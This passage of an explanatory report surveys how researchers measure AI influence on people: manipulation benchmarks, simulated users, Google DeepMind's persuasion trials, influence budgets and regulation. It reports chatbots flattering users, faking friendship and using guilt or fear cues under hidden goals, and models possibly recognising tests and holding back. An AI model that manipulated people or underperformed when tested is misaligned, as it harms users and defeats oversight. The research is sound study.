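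Researchers with the same accurate records can reach opposite conclusions if they judge by different standards. Suppose a shy man downloads a companion app to practise talking to people. A year later he has stopped trying to meet anyone and says he is happy. The app never deceived or pressured him. It failed him if judged by the preferences he had at the start, but succeeded if judged by the ones he has now. A researcher who looked only for manipulation would find nothing wrong, while one who considered friendship an objective good would be worried.

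Researchers can condemn the clearest cases without first settling the philosophy. What the AI did to Nora is plainly excusable under only one of the five standards, later preferences, and the AI created those preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences count. For cases like the shy man's, researchers should state which standard they are using and check whether another would change their conclusion. They also need to record what people want before the AI can change it.

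## How can AI's influence on people be measured?

To measure an AI's influence on people, researchers need evidence of what the AI did and a baseline to compare those people with. The cheapest methods examine only what a model writes. Experiments on people cost more but can show whether anyone changed. Researchers have so far tried only some of the measures they have proposed for changes over years or across a whole country.

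### What do benchmarks score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. A company can run one before release without exposing any users to the model.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots for dark patterns, a web-design term for features that push users into doing things they didn't intend. It uses 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's own products, faking friendship to keep the user talking, flattery, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it ("sneaking"). For example, a prompt might ask a chatbot to rank chatbots, to test whether it puts its own developer's first.

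Three language models judged the answers of 14 chatbots and flagged a dark pattern in 48% of conversations on average. Sneaking was the most common (79%) and flattery the least (13%). The chatbots date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't describe current ones. They also don't show how often ordinary users met such behaviour, since the prompts were designed to provoke it. The average also combines manipulation with other problems. For example, a chatbot that writes misinformation on request may do harm, but it isn't manipulating the person who asked. A company could therefore lower its chatbot's average by making it refuse such requests, even if it flattered users as much as before.

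*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six ways an AI assistant might support human agency. It defines agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through their actions.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average over 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information instead of guessing | 24.2% |
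| Avoiding value manipulation | Respecting an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, instead of steering the user towards money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Pointing out the one false claim in a paragraph of facts | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaving a choice such as whether to quit a job to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
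| Maintaining social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

A language model wrote the 500 test messages for each behaviour. Another model scored the replies, starting each at ten points and deducting some for each fault on a list. In the learning tests, for example, an assistant lost seven points for giving the final answer and four for asking no guiding questions.

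To check the automated scoring, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the automated scores agreed with the average human rating at 0.58. Individual people agreed with the average of the other raters at only 0.32. So the automated scoring is at least as reliable as one person's opinion, but people disagree a lot about which answers support someone's agency.

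That disagreement makes the scores hard to interpret. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about 90% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Someone who thinks AI companionship is harmless wouldn't call this a decline. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to train models to raise these scores, which seems wise, because a model could learn to ask unnecessary clarifying questions. Each test is also a single message and reply, so it can't detect influence that builds up over a long conversation.

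### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Researchers often have a language model play the user so that they can test longer conversations cheaply. Williams and colleagues did this when they trained a chatbot to win simulated users' approval. The results apply to people only if the simulated users react as people would.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, checked this with records of real conversations in which an AI had either challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Huang compared the real user's next message with one that a language model wrote in the user's place. Among the real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, which ran on a GPT-6 model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. The difference in sensitivity is

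(27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points

In some of its other replies, the simulator insisted indirectly, for example by restating a request as if the AI had misread it. Counting those replies as pushback narrows the gap to between 5 and 8 points.

The simulator's responses depended more on whether the AI was right than on whether the AI agreed with it. It pushed back after 21% of the challenges that another model judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect. For real users, the figures were 19% and 24%. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the AI agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulator, playing the same user, refuted it.

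A simulated user like this could make a chatbot that spreads falsehoods look less dangerous than it is, because the simulator would dispute claims that many people would accept. Another GPT simulator and two based on Claude were closer to real users in sensitivity, though all three pushed back far more often than people do. Developers therefore need to check each simulator against real conversations before they rely on it.

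Small changes in the instructions given to simulated users can affect test results too. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that 11 of 18 tasks moved into a different difficulty category when researchers told simulated users to be sparing with words like "please" and "sorry". Those tasks tested how well AI agents did their jobs, not whether they manipulated anyone, but a test of manipulation could be just as sensitive.

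### Why isn't it enough to read what the AI wrote?

Even a complete record of an AI's words leaves out the person's reaction. For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to consult a chatbot about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Some chatbots had a hidden aim that was bad for the user, such as making them more dependent on the chatbot, and others had a hidden aim meant to help. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

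Shen and colleagues then ran existing automated tests for manipulation, deception and persuasiveness on the conversations and compared the results with how far each person's belief had moved in either direction. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. All but one measure had a correlation between −0.05 and 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, reached only 0.14.

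The detectors may still be good at identifying manipulative language, since a guilt trip is manipulative even if the person ignores it. But a company that cuts the number of manipulative phrases in its chatbot's replies can't conclude that the chatbot now influences people less.

Asking language models to predict each person's final belief worked somewhat better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for everyone would have been almost as accurate, since people's beliefs moved by about 16 points on average. Giving the models people's demographic details and personality scores didn't consistently help.

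### How did Google DeepMind test manipulation on people?

Akbulut and colleagues measured an AI's propensity to manipulate as the share of its replies that contained manipulative cues. They measured efficacy as how much more often people changed after talking to the AI than after reading information cards. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants (3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India).

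Participants first recorded an opinion. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions:

- The AI had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative cues.
- The AI had the hidden goal but no instruction to use those cues, and it had orders not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- There was no AI, and participants read information cards that favoured one side.

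Conversations with the AI lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it.

| Domain | Opinion | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate some of a bonus of about £3 |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Invest an extra bonus of about £1 |
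| Health | Which of two supplements is better | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up some of the bonus for a trial supply |

The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, which the researchers revealed at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues counted an opinion as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned the AI's way moved at least half the remaining distance to the extreme, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as flipped if someone who had leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counts as a flip, while the much larger move from 5 to 45 doesn't.

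They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people it happens to divided by the number it doesn't happen to. Suppose 20% of people change their minds after reading the cards and 30% after talking to the AI:

odds with the cards: 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25

odds with the AI: 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.43

odds ratio: (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) ≈ 1.71

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the AI had the same effect as the cards. If 30% of people changed their minds with the AI and 20% did with the cards, the odds ratio would be 1.71, but people would be only 1.5 times as likely to change their minds with the AI. The gap between these two figures grows when the event is common.

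The percentages below come from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The odds ratios are for the AI that was instructed to manipulate, relative to the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with hidden goal only | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: opinion strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Policy: opinion flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
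| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Finance: opinion strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Finance: opinion flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 |
| Health: opinion strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |
| Health: opinion flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Health: bought a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 |

In finance and public policy, the AI clearly changed more opinions than the cards did. In finance, it also led more people to invest real money. The differences in donations and trial supplies could easily have been due to chance.

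It would be a mistake to conclude from the odds ratios that people are easy to manipulate about money and hard to manipulate about health. After talking to the AI that had instructions to manipulate, fewer people had strengthened their opinion in finance (49%) than in health (59%). The odds ratio is far higher in finance because the finance cards did so little. Akbulut and colleagues presented the health cards as reviews from people who had tried the supplements, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. With duller reviews, the same health chatbot might have looked much more powerful. (Participants also found the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive, perhaps because of safeguards on medical topics.)

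### Did more manipulation change more minds?

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, and hostility towards another group. The language model found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the AI had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when the AI had only the hidden goal. The second figure shows that an AI can use manipulative cues without being told to, just because it has a goal.

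Yet tripling the number of cues made no significant difference to people's opinions about policy. The AI strengthened 56% of opinions with the instructions and 55% without them. Perhaps people responded mostly to its ordinary arguments, which would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that facts persuade people more than psychological techniques do. The instructions did lead to more strengthened opinions in finance and more flipped ones in health, but the researchers didn't count cues in those domains because they had checked their automated judge only on policy conversations.

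People were more likely to change their minds in conversations where the AI attacked another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them, and less likely in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. The AI might have used guilt trips when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't prove that guilt trips backfire.

The cue counts are also rough. The automated judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with cues more than doubled, from 30.3% to 64.5% with the instructions and from 8.8% to 22.3% without them. A company that tested only on simulated users would have overestimated how often the AI used these cues with people.

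Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to act or spend money even though fewer of them had strengthened their opinions, so a study that measured only opinions would have missed this. But these comparisons pooled people who read cards with people who talked to the AI, so they don't show whether the AI had more or less influence on Indian participants. The policies and funds also differed between countries. Testing an AI wherever a company plans to offer it is still sensible, since these results give no reason to expect British findings to hold in India.

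### Compared with what?

Akbulut and colleagues compared an AI against one-sided cards, so their odds ratios can't show how many people would have changed their minds if nobody had tried to persuade them. A trial could answer other questions by comparing the AI against no information, balanced information, or a human adviser.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of language models with that of deliberative polls, which is supposed to represent good influence. In a deliberative poll, members of the public give their opinions on an issue, discuss it at length with balanced materials, and then give their opinions again. Using four such polls, Hewitt and colleagues found that language models influenced people's opinions substantially and tended to shift them in the same direction as deliberation did. This is mildly reassuring, but a chatbot could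 score well by frightening people into the conclusion that others had reached through careful discussion. The benchmark can also cover only subjects on which someone has held a deliberative poll.

### Can an AI have a budget for influence?

One conversation may matter less than a year of them. *Constructive Alignment* proposes an influence budget, which limits how far an AI may move someone's preferences over time. Let θ(t) stand for the person's preferences in week t. The divergence in that week is

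Δ(t) = distance between the expected θ(t) with the AI and the expected θ(t) under the baseline

and the AI stays within its budget B if

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Suppose a woman's support for a policy would stay at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 without the AI. With the AI, it is 0.55 after one week, 0.60 after two and 0.65 after three. The weekly divergences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. If the budget is 0.25, then

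after two weeks: 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, which is within the budget

after three weeks: 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, which exceeds it

The sum counts a lasting change again every week. If the AI then stopped communicating with her and her support stayed at 0.65, each further week would add another 0.15. Even a permanent shift of 0.01 would exceed the budget in the 26th week, while a jump of 0.20 that vanished after one week would never exceed it. Counting this way makes sense if lasting changes are the main worry, but a developer has to set the budget for a particular length of time.

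*Constructive Alignment* also caps the divergence in any single week. This is meant to limit the speed of change, but as written it doesn't, because Δ(t) is the person's total distance from the baseline. The cap applies equally to someone who reached 0.15 overnight and someone who took three weeks. To limit speed, a developer would need to cap how much the person's preferences move from one week to the next, which is 0.05 in this example.

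Averages can also hide an AI's influence. If an AI moves half of its users 0.3 to the left and the other half 0.3 to the right, their average opinion doesn't change. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated, which polarised its users, might therefore pass a test based on the average user.

Choosing the baseline is harder than any of this. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the AI with minimal intervention in some settings and with a human tutor in education. An AI teaching assistant that transforms a pupil's interests might seem extreme compared with no teaching but ordinary compared with a good tutor. Nobody can observe the same pupil both with and without the AI. A randomised trial solves this for groups, but to enforce a budget for one person, a company would have to predict how that person would have developed without the AI.

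### Predicting how a recommender will change its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to make such predictions before a company releases a new recommender. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's changing preferences from those choices.
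3. Use the model to simulate how the same people would respond to the new recommender.
4. Compare the simulated preferences with ones that the designers consider safe.

One study of recommender systems used two standards of safety. The first was the person's preferences at the start. The second was how the person would change if a recommender showed items at random, which the study treated as a rough substitute for natural change. The first is imperfect because people's tastes change anyway, and the second because even random recommendations can influence them.

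Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A recommender that planned ahead to maximise engagement drove these users towards one narrow set of preferences. It scored 7.49 for engagement but −0.08 by the users' original preferences. When the researchers also rewarded it for staying close to the safe standards, its engagement score fell by about 30%, to 5.28, and its score by the original preferences rose to 6.21.

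In practice, a company would have to use estimated preferences instead of true ones. The estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly, but they scored the harmful one much too highly. On a measure that combined engagement with both safety standards, the harmful recommender scored 7.17 with estimated preferences and 3.36 with true ones. The safer recommender scored 15.15 and 15.52. If this pattern held for real users, the method would be least accurate for harmful recommenders, where accuracy matters most. The method also assumes a known rule for how people choose between items, and no such rule is known for real people.

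### How many options does a person have?

An AI could leave someone's preferences alone and still take away their ability to act on them. Researchers in reinforcement learning have a measure for this called empowerment. As *Constructive Alignment* explains, it captures how strongly an agent's actions influence which future states it can reach. The usual formula relies on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

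information = uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty that remains once the action is known

Empowerment is the most information a person's actions could carry about what happens afterwards. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

If an AI housing office lets a tenant choose between two cities and always respects the choice, the tenant has 1 bit of empowerment. With four cities, the tenant would have 2 bits. If the office respects a choice between two cities only 90% of the time and otherwise assigns the other city, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If it ignores the tenant's choice and tosses a coin, or always assigns the same city, empowerment is 0.

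This measure can be used without deciding what the tenant ought to want, but it treats all distinct outcomes as equally important. Choosing freely among ten breakfast cereals gives about 3.3 bits, while a reliable switch that turns off a dangerous AI gives only 1. Someone therefore has to decide which outcomes count. They then have to work out what a person could do and what would follow, which is much harder in ordinary life than in a computer game.

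Measuring empowerment can also miss a change in the person. An AI operated on Nora to make her love her enclosure, but if it unlocked the door, she would still have her full bit of empowerment. *Constructive Alignment* therefore argues that any assessment of someone's options has to include how the AI affects their beliefs and preferences. A researcher could check both whether Nora can leave and whether the AI has changed her desire to leave.

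### Can anyone measure a whole society's influence?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for the economy, culture and the state. None of them measures human influence directly.

| System | Possible indicators | Why they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and capital, and the share of major company decisions that AI makes | People may still own the AI and set its aims |
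| Culture | The share of popular content that AI mostly produces, and how common close relationships with AI are | People may choose AI-made songs freely and find them worthwhile |
| State | How complex laws are, and how much courts, ministries and security forces rely on AI | Laws were hard to read long before AI |

These indicators measure how much AI does, not how much people control. A tax office could use AI for nearly all its work and still follow every instruction from an elected government, while another could employ thousands of people who approve whatever the AI recommends.

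A more direct test would be to see what happens when people disagree with the AI. Auditors could record how often officials overrule its recommendations and whether the decision then changes. Officials might rarely overrule the AI because its recommendations are good, so auditors could insert some bad ones and count how many the officials catch. The government could also switch the system off for a week to see whether its staff can still do the work. Such drills would test whether people could regain control, which matters more for judging if disempowerment would be permanent than how much of the work AI does.

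### What do companies and regulators do with these measurements?

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Google published earlier results from Akbulut and colleagues in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. But even an odds ratio of 4.76 isn't enough on its own to show whether a model has reached that level, because participants were dividing imaginary money between invented funds.

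In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe harms from advanced models. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its models for political campaigning. Rules for customers can reduce deliberate misuse, but they don't help when a model influences people in ways that nobody planned. That same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. A test of political persuasion probably wouldn't have caught that problem either, because the model was agreeing with people instead of arguing with them.

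Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit people's vulnerabilities, to distort their behaviour in ways that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's aim or only its effect, so a regulator needn't prove intent. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also asks developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

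Akbulut and colleagues point out that these rules define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. A chatbot that tries to make users feel guilty but never succeeds would have a high propensity to manipulate, yet it might not break the law. Violations are also hard to prove, because an ethical experiment can't deliberately cause significant harm. Regulators have to extrapolate from low-stakes trials or look for evidence among people an AI has already harmed.

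### Why might a reassuring result be wrong?

Trials have to limit harm to participants, which restricts what they can find. Shen and colleagues avoided dangerous subjects, and the participants in Google DeepMind's trials risked only small bonuses. When more is at stake, people could be harder to manipulate because they would be more careful, or easier because people in real trouble may be more desperate for advice.

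Trials can also miss rare but serious harm. Sharma and colleagues found severe cases in about one in 1,300 of Claude's conversations. At that rate, a trial with 1,035 conversations would probably include one such case or none. The average effect can therefore be small even when a few people are seriously harmed, and researchers need records from real use to find those cases.

Both trials measured beliefs immediately after one conversation. This can overstate lasting influence, because much of persuasion's effect fades. It can also miss changes that take months to develop, such as growing dependence.

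A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Benchmarks are probably the easiest to recognise, because they can include unrealistic users, such as one who cares more about palindromes than money. A conversation with a human participant looks more natural, but an instruction to pursue a hidden goal could still reveal that it is a test. If a model held back during a test, the results would understate both its inclination to manipulate and its ability to do so.

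Companies could measure influence during ordinary use, when a model would have little reason to treat a conversation as a test. With users' consent, a company could randomly give some of them a new model and leave others with the old one, then survey both groups for several months about their opinions, habits and relationships. This would show only how the two models' effects differ, so it would miss any effect they share equally, such as making people dependent. To detect that, some participants would have to go without a chatbot. The company would also have to let outside researchers see the results.
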